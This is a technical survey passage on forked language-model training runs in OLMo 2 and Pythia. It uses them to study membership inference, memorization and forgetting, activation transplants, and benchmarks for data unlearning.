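A run with another data order is almost as good a reference as the exact control. On documents that neither run had trained on, the two AI2 runs differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. This variation accounts for only about 12% of the variance between pairs. But both AI2 runs used the same data, and an outsider who had to guess the mixture would probably get a worse reference.

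Without a reference model, a high score mostly means that a text is easy to predict. The AUC fell almost to chance because the pairs were matched on predictability. Most benchmarks for membership inference do not assign documents at random. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, is built from the data that OLMo models were trained on. According to Banaei and colleagues, it matches members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary but not on difficulty. For mid-training data, the methods in *OLMo-Detect* found an average of 11% of members with the 1B model and 32% with the 32B model, at a 5% false-positive rate. Larger models may reveal much more about their training data than OLMo 2 1B does, but some of the difference could come from members being easier to predict.

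### Spillover to documents the model never saw

The gain on held-out documents is a spillover effect, since those documents were not inserted. It was largest for arXiv, which accounted for 90% of the inserted tokens.

| Source | Tokens inserted | Average gain of documents not inserted |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 60.8 million | 0.0421 |
| Wikipedia, new to the model | 1.6 million | 0.0107 |
| StackExchange | 0.8 million | 0.0066 |
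| Wikipedia, edited versions of known pages | 4.0 million | 0.0044 |

The background group of arXiv papers gained 0.0440, so the result does not depend on how the researchers chose the partners. Training on thousands of papers probably made the model better at scientific text in general. The amount of inserted text is not the only influence, though, since the edited Wikipedia pages received more tokens than the new ones but showed a smaller change. Perhaps the model had less to learn from pages whose originals it already knew.

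Spillover can make a membership test unreliable if it uses the wrong comparison text. Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with collections of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Larger collections would not fix this, because the difference between the two sources is systematic.

The effect of training on one version of a document can also carry over to another version. In one group of pairs, the researchers trained the model on a paper's LaTeX source (the code its author wrote to typeset it). The effect on text extracted from the paper's PDF was about 35% as large as the effect on the source, although the confidence interval runs from 10% to 53%. This comparison replaced one that failed because the held-out papers were in PDF form and the inserted ones in LaTeX, so even the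 control model separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.84.

#### Was it really the inserted text?

The treated run's different hardware and software could account for part of the gain on documents that were not inserted. The number of processors is probably not the main cause, because AI2's runs with seeds 42 and 42069 used 256 and 64 processors and still matched almost exactly on average. The software options are harder to rule out, but they would have to improve results on arXiv more than on other text, so the inserted papers are the more likely explanation. An unchanged replay would settle the question, but it would require another 50-billion-token run.

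The effect of inclusion is much less vulnerable to this problem. Each inserted document and its similar held-out partner are run through the same two models, so a hardware difference cancels out unless it affects inserted documents more than held-out ones.

A more basic limit is that 7,814 documents were inserted together. The 0.0221 is the average effect of including a document alongside thousands of others, not the effect of adding it alone. The spillover also made individual documents harder to identify, because it moved held-out documents by very different amounts (standard deviation 0.0286). A comparison of two runs that differed in only one document would not have this source of noise.

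The researchers chose the gain as their score before the experiment. They added most of the other analyses afterwards, including the standardized score, the separate thresholds, the tests on collections, and the work on timing and post-training. The average effect is so clear that this hardly matters, but the improvement from the standardized score is more open to doubt until somebody tests it on new data.

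### Repeated copies and post-training

Inserting an arXiv paper more than once increased the effect almost in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 |

A curve of the form $r^a$, where $r$ is the number of copies, fitted these results best with $a=1.00$. With 32 copies, the probability of a typical token roughly doubled. The effect showed no sign of levelling off, but the experiment did not test more than 32 copies.

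Repeated documents are much easier to identify. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test found 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, so the threshold depended on one or two held-out papers, and the percentages are rough.

Spacing the copies out seemed to make little difference. The final effect was 0.0757 for papers with four copies packed into 1% of the run and 0.0802 for those with four copies spread over the whole stage. The packed group had only 60 pairs, so a small advantage either way could easily go unnoticed.

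Banaei and colleagues then put both models through AI2's post-training recipe, which turns a base model into a chat assistant. The recipe consists of supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Both models received the same data in the same order. The effect fell to 0.0155 after fine-tuning and rose to 0.0199 after preference optimization. At the step that corresponds to AI2's released chat model, it was 0.0196, or 89% of its value before post-training.

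The evidence about individual documents held up less well. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and $d_z$ fell from 0.71 to 0.55. By the formula above, a test on a collection would take about 21 pairs instead of 13. The correlation between a pair's difference before and after the full recipe was only 0.32, so post-training also changed which documents stood out. Developers therefore cannot rely on post-training to remove the traces of a training document, though it may change which documents an auditor can detect.

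### Forgetting hidden by the learning rate

A document's position in the mid-training run appears to make little difference to its effect on the finished model. Over the first 90% of the stage, the effect rises by 0.00036 nats per token for every 1,000 updates that insertion is delayed. A document from update 2,000 has nearly the same effect as one from update 20,000, which could suggest that the model forgets almost nothing.

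The intermediate checkpoints gave a very different result. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 checkpoints of the treated run and the control. Before a document was inserted, the difference within its pair was close to zero. It jumped at the first checkpoint after insertion and then shrank. The peak in the table is the effect at that checkpoint, and the last column is the product of the other two.

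| Inserted | Peak effect | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

Documents seen early in mid-training had a much larger effect at first, but most of it faded, while late documents kept most of their small effect. These differences almost cancel, so a document's effect at the final checkpoint hardly depends on when the model saw it.

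Both fit the explanation that Lesci and colleagues suggested for Pythia, in which a higher learning rate makes the model store more of a new text but also overwrite more of the old ones. With a linear decay to zero, the learning rate at a fraction $x$ of the way through the stage is proportional to $1-x$, and the remaining updates account for $(1-x)^2$ of the stage's summed learning rate. Halfway through, half of the updates remain but only a quarter of the summed learning rate. At 90%, only 1% of that sum remains, so later updates should overwrite little of a document seen at that point.

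*Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained models to name the web page that answers a search query, provides some support for using this sum. How well a model retained a query–page pair depended on the cumulative learning rate after the exposure, not on the number of steps. Models retained pairs followed by 5,900 steps at a very low learning rate as well as they retained later pairs. This task differs from predicting documents, but the result suggests that the number of steps since an exposure is the wrong measure for predicting forgetting.

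The learning rate does not fully explain the results in OLMo 2. Between the middle of the first group of insertions and the middle of the last, the learning rate fell to about a tenth of its value, while the peak effect fell only to about a quarter. Some of this mismatch arises because early documents had already lost part of their effect by the next checkpoint, when it was measured. The true peaks were therefore higher than measured, and the true shares left at the end were lower than 21% and 82%. Position in the data could also matter independently of the learning rate.

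The final effect also varied somewhat with when a document was inserted. It rose by 0.00036 per 1,000 updates, which adds up to nearly 0.008 over the first 90% of the stage, about a third of the average effect. Documents inserted after update 20,000 ended at only about 0.018 on average, so the effect must have fallen again for the very last ones. The best-remembered documents were probably those inserted late in the stage, but before the learning rate became tiny.

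### Training re-evaluation curves

Work on whole training runs has found the same pattern. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, took finished models and scored them again on every batch of their training data, in the original order. If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\theta_T$ the final weights, the training re-evaluation curve is

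$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t)=\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\theta_T),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, so lower values are better. With shuffled data, the batches are equally difficult on average, and a dip in the curve shows which part of training the final model remembers best. It measures the same thing as the effect at OLMo 2's final checkpoint, but without a control run or inserted documents. Like any measurement of the final model alone, it cannot tell a weak first effect from a strong one that faded.

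Bergsma and colleagues measured about 600 of these curves, for models from 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the curve reached its minimum shortly before the end of training and then rose. In another schedule, the rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The loss on new text then fell steadily, but the final model did best on batches from before the drop.

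They then tested whether the dip is a good place for valuable data. They trained ten models with 610 million parameters, each with 5 billion tokens of a code-heavy mixture in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules they tried, the model trained on the mixture at the dip did best on held-out text of the same kind. Putting the best data at the very end, as is common, may therefore waste some of it.

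The shape of the curve is fairly predictable. AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With a learning rate of $\eta_i$ at step $i$ and a decay setting of $\lambda$, the share of the update from step $i$ in the final weights is

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

The first factor is larger when the learning rate is high, and the product is smaller when much training follows. The same two opposing effects appear in the OLMo 2 results. But $c_i$ alone overestimated how much the models retained from early batches, so Bergsma and colleagues added a correction that reduces the influence of those batches. They fitted it on the smallest models, and the predicted curves for larger models correlated with the real ones at about 0.98.

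That correction must matter a lot in OLMo 2's mid-training. With AI2's settings, $\eta\lambda$ starts at about 0.0000074 and falls to zero over nearly 24,000 updates, so weight decay would remove only about 8% of an early update. Yet 79% of the measured effect disappeared, so nearly all of the forgetting must have come from later updates that changed what the earlier ones had stored. In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers were the most involved in both memorization and forgetting.

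### Does this resolve the disagreement about Pythia?

Biderman and colleagues found that a text's position in training barely affected whether the finished model could recite it, while Lesci and colleagues found that position and learning rate clearly affected memorization. The OLMo 2 experiment might explain the difference. Tests of the checkpoints would show large effects that later cancel out, so tests of the final model would show almost none.

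This can only be part of the answer, because the recency effect that Lesci and colleagues found at step 95,000 shows no such cancellation. The learning rate schedule may explain the difference. Pythia's learning rate was still fairly high at that point, so recent texts had caused fairly large updates, and there had been little training since to erase them.

Pythia's learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, whereas OLMo 2's fell to zero. We therefore expect the last texts Pythia saw to keep more of an advantage than they did in OLMo 2, though perhaps less than at step 95,000. Banaei and colleagues warn that the flat result depends on their schedule. *Position* cites another study in which memorization rose sharply at the end of training and memorization of earlier data faded unless the model saw that data again, so the flat result is not universal.

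The exact-match test that Biderman and colleagues used is also too coarse to detect an effect of this size. An average gain of 0.0221 nats per token adds up to 0.7 nats over 32 tokens, which makes the passage about twice as probable but would rarely turn a failure into a perfect recitation. A direct check would be to estimate how position affects log-likelihood in finished Pythia models trained on the standard Pile, since their training didn't include a second pass through the data.

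### Can a forgotten text come back?

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, report that models' memory of some texts does not fade at all. They studied sequences that Pythia 1B and Amber 7B had apparently trained on only once, and kept only those that were hard to compress, to exclude simple patterns. They gave each model 32 tokens of a sequence and counted how many edits would turn its continuation into the actual next 64 tokens. For Pythia, they repeated this test every 3,000 training steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000.

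The average number of edits showed no clear trend, but the number for individual sequences rose and fell. The model could not recite some sequences at step 10,000 but recited them almost perfectly by step 19,000, with no further exposure that the researchers could find. They call this latent memorization. They think the text remains stored in the weights, and that further training acts like random noise that can hide or reveal it.

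To test this, Duan and colleagues made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a little random noise to the weights of each, and kept the best continuation. This already recovered many of the sequences that would reappear later, but not sequences that never reappeared or that the model had yet to train on. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the latent sequences. These sequences also had a lower loss than the others, so a simple check of log-likelihood would reveal many of them.

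This need not contradict the rapid forgetting in OLMo 2, because the two studies measured different parts of the process. In OLMo 2, about 61% of the effect had faded 4,000 to 6,000 updates after an insertion. Duan and colleagues first measured at step 10,000, when much of the fading may already have happened. Most of their sequences were also far from memorized throughout. Since the model never recited these texts, the average number of edits would stay steady even if the probabilities were falling.

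The model also probably saw these texts more than once. Duan and colleagues removed sequences with a matching stretch of 30 or more tokens elsewhere in the data, but looser copies would pass this filter. Their published examples include an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel and a standard disclaimer from a blog. Many variants of both probably appear in the Pile, so the model may have learned the template rather than that particular copy. The comparison with unseen sequences does not rule this out, because those sequences were not chosen to be equally predictable.

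To test the two explanations, a researcher could fork Pythia from a checkpoint saved before the exposure, replace the sequence with other text, and train to step 19,000. If the model still produced the sequence, the single exposure could not have been responsible.

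## How do forked pairs help test interpretability and unlearning methods?

Interpretability researchers try to find where a model stores a text and how it recalls it. Unlearning researchers try to remove a text's influence from a finished model. Both usually have no known answer to check their results against, because nobody knows what the model would be like without that text. A forked pair makes this check possible because the researcher knows exactly which text went into the treated run, and the control run shows how the model behaves without it.

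Suppose an interpretability method identifies 50 neurons in the treated model as storing an inserted poem. The researcher can apply the same method to the control model, which never trained on the poem. If it identifies mostly the same neurons there, those neurons probably respond to verse in general.

### Comparing weights, comparing activations and transplanting them

The simplest comparison is to subtract the control model's weights from the treated model's. If a few layers store the inserted text, those layers should show unusually large differences. But forks drift apart even on identical data, and some layers may drift more than others in every run. Suppose layer 5 differs by 0.9% between the treated and control models, and the other layers by about 0.6%. If a second control run also differs from the first by 0.9% in layer 5, the inserted text may not explain the larger difference there.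 Averaging the weight differences over several pairs helps, because random drift takes a different direction each time, while any consistent effect of the text remains. A large difference still does not show that the model uses those weights to recall the text.

Giving both models the same input and comparing their activations, the numbers their layers compute, shows at which layer and token they begin to process it differently. Drift also produces such differences, and spillover can change how the treated model handles all similar text. A better measure is how much more the two models differ on the inserted text than on a similar text that neither trained on. Making the same comparison between two control runs shows how large that figure can be by chance.

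Transplanting activations tests cause more directly. The researcher copies some activations from the treated model into the control while the control processes the same prompt, then lets the control finish. If the control now produces text it never trained on, the copied activations carried enough information for it to do so. But the control might have predicted the next word without the transplant, and a transplant might fail only because the two models have diverged too much to use each other's activations.

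### Verbatim memorization in Pythia forks

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used forked Pythia pairs to study how models learn to recite text word for word. They collected 100 256-token passages published after the Pile was compiled and made a version of each with its tokens shuffled. The treated runs trained on Pythia's deduplicated data with some of these passages swapped in.

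Both runs in a pair used the same settings, which differed from Pythia's. To fit training on one processor, Huang and colleagues used windows of 256 tokens instead of 2,048 and batches of 128 or 40 sequences instead of 1,024. They kept the learning rate constant and built a substitute optimizer state by first training on a million examples. Like the forks by Sobotka and colleagues, these pairs therefore do not reconstruct Pythia's training.

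#### How much repetition does recitation need?

Huang and colleagues tested a single exposure by putting a passage in the first batch of a 200-step fork from step 80,000. Recitation peaked 25 to 100 steps later. Even at its peak, with 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite only about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's and the batches were much smaller, and both differences favour memorization. A Pythia model of this size is therefore very unlikely to have learned to recite an arbitrary long passage from one exposure.

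Some sequences seem to contradict this. Of the sequences that the released 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite, 94% appeared at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues examined the rarer 6% by hand. About half followed templates, and a fifth had near-copies that an exact search had missed. The rest were number sequences, repetitions or combinations of common phrases. In the published examples, a checkpoint saved before the text appeared in training could already produce it or something close. This supports the suspicion that the "latent" memories Duan and colleagues found were partly templates.

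With repetition, the forks did memorize the passages. When a passage appeared once every 10,000 windows, the 160-million-parameter model learned to recite roughly 50 tokens on average. The 2.8-billion-parameter model recited longer stretches after 20 exposures than the smaller model did after 40. Even the lower rate tested, once every 50,000 windows, is heavy repetition, equal to one copy every 12.8 million tokens, or more than 23,000 copies over a full Pythia run.

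#### Why did later checkpoints memorize more?

Huang and colleagues forked from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 and trained each fork on the same text at the same learning rate. Forks from later checkpoints learned to recite longer stretches of the text. This seems to conflict with Chang, Park and colleagues, who found that late checkpoints gained no more from each exposure than earlier ones, and with Kim and colleagues, who found that late checkpoints learned less.

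The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. Recitation requires an exact match, and a better model can predict more of the tokens without having memorized them. In one set of forks, the control could predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens without training on the passages. The same gain in probability could therefore produce a longer recitation at a later checkpoint. But later checkpoints also recited longer stretches of the shuffled passages, which are very hard to predict, so better prediction is not the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues do not report repeating the runs, and each run contained only four to ten passages, so small differences between checkpoints could be noise.

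#### What the transplants found

For the transplants, Huang and colleagues used 160-million-parameter forks from step 80,000 and 120 passages that the treated model had memorized. They gave both models the start of a passage, copied activations from the treated model into the control, and checked whether the control then predicted the next memorized tokens. They left out tokens the control could predict by itself.

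Copying the output of the last layer gave the right next token 85% of the time. Very little computation follows that layer, so this mainly shows that the two models were compatible. Some transplants produced two memorized tokens in a row, but almost none produced four. No single layer's activations on the prompt seem to contain the whole passage.

They then asked whether recall depends on weights that had changed because of the passage. For a feed-forward layer, they compared three transplants. One copied the activations around the layer but not those going through it, the next also copied the layer's input, and the last copied its output instead of its input. If $p$ is the share of transplants that produce the memorized token, the score is

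$$R=\frac{p_{\text{input}}-p_{\text{around}}}{p_{\text{output}}-p_{\text{around}}}.$$

Suppose these shares are 10% for the activations around the layer, 40% with its input and 60% with its output. Then $R$ is 30/50, or 60%. When the researcher copies only the input, the control processes it with its own weights, which were never trained on the passage. A high $R$ therefore means that the layer had already learned most of what it needed from ordinary language modelling.

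$R$ was above 50% in most layers, for both the feed-forward and attention components. It was only about 30% for the feed-forward components in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these components probably store memorized information. Drift could also lower $R$, since a layer that stores nothing about the passage might still respond differently in the two models. Transplanting between two treated runs that had both memorized the passage would test for drift. If $R$ were also about 30% in that test, the low score would reflect drift.

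A separate experiment gives some support for the role of feed-forward layers. With the attention weights frozen and passages repeated every 10,000 windows, the model still memorized about 80% as many tokens as it did with all its weights trainable. Huang and colleagues concluded that memorization requires changes to the feed-forward layers but can largely reuse existing attention. However, the feed-forward layers contain 35% of Pythia's weights and the attention heads only 17%, so capacity may explain some of the difference.

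#### Unlearning tests without a control

Huang and colleagues also tested three unlearning methods, but they used GPT-Neo 125M, a small model that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, rather than their forks. After unlearning, they tried about a thousand variants of each original prompt, changing the words or the starting point, and recorded the longest recitation.

| Method | Original prompt | Different starting point | Different words |
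|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 tokens | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Pruning 0.1% of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the text less probable. For this method and sparse fine-tuning, the variants raised the share of continuations the model could recite in full from 22% to 56%. Pruning was more robust but often made the model produce repetitive text.

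The results show that blocking one prompt does not remove a text, but not how much of the remaining recitation came from memory of that text. Taking the best of a thousand attempts favours long matches, and some prompts included up to 20 extra tokens of the passage. One example was a standard notice from California court opinions, which a model might complete even without training on that copy. A control fork given the same thousand prompts would have provided a baseline.

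Later work supports the need for that baseline. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which combines many data experiments in a single training run, took 1,000 sequences that OLMo 2 1B could recite and removed every exact copy from the training data. A model trained on the edited data could still recite a significant fraction of them, some perhaps because near-copies remained in the data.

### The model that never saw the text

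The usual aim of data unlearning is to produce the model that the same training would have given without the unwanted text. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call this goal retrain equivalence. They measure how far an unlearned model $\theta_u$ is from the retrained one $\theta_r$ by averaging the squared difference between their predictions on $m$ test inputs:

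$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert f(\theta_u,x_i)-f(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert^2.$$

A control fork can stand in for $\theta_r$ and takes less compute, because it repeats only the training after the text first appears. If copies of the text appear from the beginning of training, the fork saves no compute.

Repeating the control shows how small $d$ can reasonably be. If two controls differ by 0.02 on this measure, an unlearned model that is 0.02 from one of them is as close as can be expected. A method can also overshoot, for example by making the model refuse every question about a person. Such a model differs from one that never read about the person, and its refusals may reveal that someone asked for the data to be removed.

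Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built an unlearning benchmark from matched pairs of models, but trained each model from scratch instead of forking it. The "perturbed" model trained on the same web text as the "standard" model, plus book passages, invented biographies and test questions that appeared up to 256 times. Each model in the largest pair has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, which took about 2.4 × 10²² operations. If the inserted text were confined to the last tenth of training, a control could be forked at the start of that tenth and would need a tenth as many operations.

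The benchmark required a method to remove half of the texts that appeared 256 times while leaving the other half alone. Wei and colleagues tested three methods, and none reached the target. All three moved the model towards the standard model on the texts to be removed, but they also damaged its performance on the texts it should have kept and on similar texts it had never seen. Testing only the texts to be removed would have made the methods look much more precise than they were.

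Recent unlearning studies often use OLMo or Pythia for their public training data, without building pretraining forks. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) used OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B because the unlearning targets could be verified as absent from their pretraining data. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) sorted facts by how often they appeared in OLMo's data and tried to remove them from a released 7-billion-parameter model. Those facts were in the model's actual pretraining data, but the model has no counterpart trained without them.

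### Using earlier checkpoints to remove data

Saved checkpoints can also be part of the unlearning method. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, describe a method called model state arithmetic, or MSA. It starts from a checkpoint $\theta_0$ saved before the model trained on the unwanted text. Fine-tuning that checkpoint on the text gives $\theta_1$, and $\theta_1-\theta_0$ estimates how the text changes the weights. Subtracting a multiple of this from the final model $\theta_D$ should undo the change. If there is also text to protect, fine-tuning on a sample of it gives $\theta_2$, and the full formula is

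$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_D-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)+\beta(\theta_2-\theta_0).$$

Task vectors, an older method, calculate the same kind of difference by training the final model further on the text. Because that model has already been trained on the text, the result may be a poorer estimate of what the text originally changed.

Earlier checkpoint-based methods needed more storage or compute. Rezaei and colleagues explain that amnesiac unlearning saves individual training updates so that developers can subtract them later. Saving every update for Pythia 1.4B would take about 800 terabytes at four bytes per weight. Another method, Rewind-to-Delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains again on the data to be kept. This is close to building a control fork and takes about as much compute.

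Rezaei and colleagues tested MSA on OLMo 2 7B with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 fictional authors. They fine-tuned the model on all the authors, then tried to remove 10% of them. The "ideal" model trained only on the rest. GPT-4o judged whether each answer most resembled the true one, the ideal model's answer or a false one. The MSA rows give the number of tokens the earlier checkpoint had trained on, out of about 4 trillion.

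| Model | Forgot the removed facts | Matched the ideal model's answers | Kept the other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Ideal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| MSA, 3,859 billion tokens | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| MSA, 500 billion tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Task vector | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

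RMU, a method that disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted text, did best at forgetting and at keeping the other facts. But models treated with RMU often refused to answer, so they rarely behaved like the ideal model. MSA came closer, and it worked about as well with a checkpoint from more than 100 billion tokens earlier as with the one just before TOFU, though the older checkpoint did more damage to the facts the model should have kept.

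MSA's best score for matching the ideal model, 0.45, is hard to interpret. The ideal model can only guess at facts about authors it never read about, and a second model trained on the same data might guess differently. Scoring that second model against the first would show what score is realistically possible. The ideal model's own score of 0.99 presumably comes from comparing its answers with themselves. Rezaei and colleagues also used the ideal model's answers to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which a developer without such a model could not do.

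Another benchmark, RESTOR, trains a model on false statements about real people and things, then tests whether unlearning restores its earlier knowledge. This training lowered OLMo's accuracy from 49.8% to 37.6%. MSA raised it to 47.8% with the latest checkpoint and 45.7% with the one at 500 billion tokens, while the best other method reached 40.3%. This is stronger evidence that old checkpoints are useful, because the score depends on correct answers rather than one model's guesses.

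On MUSE-Books, where a model has to forget four books, MSA sometimes overshot. A membership test had an AUC of 1.00 before unlearning and 0.45 for the ideal model. With the 2.2-trillion-token checkpoint, MSA lowered the AUC to 0.04. Any value below the ideal counts as full success in the comparison table, but an AUC of 0.04 is as revealing as 0.96 because an attacker can reverse the test. A separate privacy score in the same study shows the problem.

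All three benchmarks add the unwanted text by fine-tuning after pretraining. A harder test would apply MSA to text from the middle of Pythia's or OLMo's pretraining. The recorded data order would show which checkpoints came before the first exposure to that text, and a control fork would be the ideal model.

### Is recently learned text easier to remove?

Text inserted shortly before a test may be an easy target for these methods. Text that a model learned early and saw many times might be harder to separate from much of what it learned later. This comparison combines two factors, how long ago the model learned the text and how often it saw it, which may have different effects.

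The evidence on age mostly contradicts the objection. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, changing only where a set of refusals to unsafe requests came in the training order. They then tried to remove the refusals with three methods. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, removal was slowest when the refusals had come last. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the log-probability of refusals fell by 2.9 when they had come last, and by between 7.2 and 14.9 when they had come earlier.

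One reason may be that later training had already weakened the older refusals. In Rezaei and colleagues' tests on a smaller Llama model, the score for forgetting the TOFU facts rose from 0.05 just after training on them to 0.48 after another 20 million tokens of web text, without any attempt at unlearning. Wei and colleagues' timing experiments fit this too. Models trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining no longer retained them at the end, while those trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than models trained on them throughout.

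There is less evidence on repeated exposure. Rezaei and colleagues trained the small Llama model on TOFU, then web text, then TOFU again. MSA scored 0.76 for forgetting, compared with 0.81 when the model had trained on TOFU once. That slight drop could be noise. The choice of checkpoint mattered more, as MSA scored only 0.67 when it used checkpoints from after the first exposure. If near-copies of a text appear throughout pretraining, there may be no checkpoint from before the model first saw one.

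Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training history matters. In a linear model, gradient ascent multiplies any existing difference between two models in the directions that affect the unwanted text. If each step increases that difference by 10%, it grows 117-fold in 50 steps. Language models are not linear, but the result suggests that even chance differences between forks could grow during unlearning. Researchers should therefore test a method on several repeated forks.

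To test the objection, a researcher could vary when a model learns a passage while keeping how well it remembers the passage the same. One fork might insert four copies near the end of training, and another might spread enough copies over an earlier stretch to leave the same gain in log-likelihood over the control. The researcher would then apply the same unlearning method to both forks. If the passage took more steps to remove from the second fork, or removing it did more damage to other text, the objection would be right, but because of the passage's history rather than the strength of the memory.

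## When can a short fork stand in for training from scratch?

Suppose a researcher removes every document about a disease from the last 10% of a training run, and accuracy on questions about the disease falls from 70% to 60%. The fork shows that those late documents raised accuracy by ten percentage points. It doesn't show what the model would be like if its data had never mentioned the disease, because the forked model had already trained on the first 90% of the text, including any documents about the disease.

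The gap between the two answers has an exact form. Let $F(a,b)$ be the final score of a model that trains on text $a$ before the branch point and text $b$ after it, with 0 for the original text and 1 for the changed text. The fork measures $F(0,1)-F(0,0)$, and training from scratch measures $F(1,1)-F(0,0)$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$F(1,1)-F(0,1),$$

the effect of changing the early text when the later text has changed too. If a model trained without any of the documents scored 35%, the full effect would be 35 points, of which the fork would have found ten.

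This term is zero when the change leaves the text before the branch point unchanged. For a document that first appears after the branch point, the fork and the from-scratch run are the same experiment, apart from chance variation.

### Why the answers can differ

If a model has already seen the same material, removing it later seems to matter less than it does. This may be one reason Nadkarni and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 forks still learned many facts after the latest documents naming both halves of each fact were removed.

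Early training text also affects how well a model learns later. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained 86-million-parameter models on text without arithmetic, then gave them the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. A model first trained on code solved 130 of 200 new problems, while one first trained on web text solved 26. A fork from the start of the arithmetic phase could show which arithmetic examples helped, but not that the code had prepared the model to learn from them. The comparison may rest on one run of each kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

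A change made throughout training acts at every learning rate in the schedule, while one made in a fork acts only at the rates after the branch point. A short fork also stops before the model has had much time to forget, so it can overstate how much of an insertion would survive to the end of training.

Short forks also tend to concentrate the changed text. A hundred copies of a passage would appear about once every 1,430 steps if spread over a full Pythia run, but once every ten steps in a 1,000-step fork. Earlier exposure makes the effect of a removal look too weak, while concentration and the lack of forgetting make the effect of an insertion look too strong, so no single correction can account for all these differences.

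### Invented taxonomies at different branch points

*Latent Taxonomies*, by Sobotka and colleagues, studied whether models extend an invented creature's habits to its close relatives. It also tested how the branch point changes what a model learns from the same new text.

Eight invented creatures form a family tree of four pairs, and the pairs form two larger groups. The text contains no names for these groups, only statements of which creature has which habit. Closer relatives share more habits. The two members of a pair share six, creatures from different pairs in the same larger group share four, and creatures from different larger groups share two. One creature also has a "probe" habit that is never attributed to its partner in the text. Each of the six creatures outside that pair has a "control" habit of its own.

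After training, the researchers measured how readily the model attributed the probe habit to the partner, $E$, compared with the control habits. With $P$ for the probe habit and $C_1,\dots,C_6$ for the controls, the induction advantage is

$$\log p(P\mid E)-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\log p(C_i\mid E),$$

averaged over 12 sentence patterns. If the probe habit has a log-probability of −3.0 and the controls average −4.2, the advantage is 1.2 nats, which makes the probe habit about 3.3 times as probable as a typical control.

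Both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B extended the probe habit to the partner more than the control habits. This advantage disappeared when the shared habits were removed from the text, so the models must have used those habits to group the creatures. A clustering method applied to the models' activations recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly the whole tree from Pythia 160M, but failed on the same models before they had trained on the invented text.

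#### Later checkpoints generalized more

The researchers then inserted the same taxonomy at branch points from the beginning to the end of pretraining, which lasted 143,000 steps for Pythia 160M and 1.9 million for OLMo 2 1B. At each branch point, the ordinary text resumed from the matching place in the original data order. They used the same learning rate at every branch point, so its decline over the original run can't explain differences between them, but late checkpoints faced a bigger jump in the rate.

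The induction advantage was larger at later checkpoints, with a few exceptions. Each result was the average of three runs with different invented words, so one favorable set of words is unlikely to have produced the trend.

The fork from step 0 comes closest to training from scratch. It used the same number of exposures and the same learning rate as the other forks, but its model had only just begun to learn English, and it generalized less. A fork from a late checkpoint would therefore overstate what a model learns from this text early in training. The step-0 fork still differs from a full run because it ended after 10,000 small batches, while a model with the taxonomy in its data throughout would continue training on it as it became more capable.

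#### Earlier categories interfere with new ones

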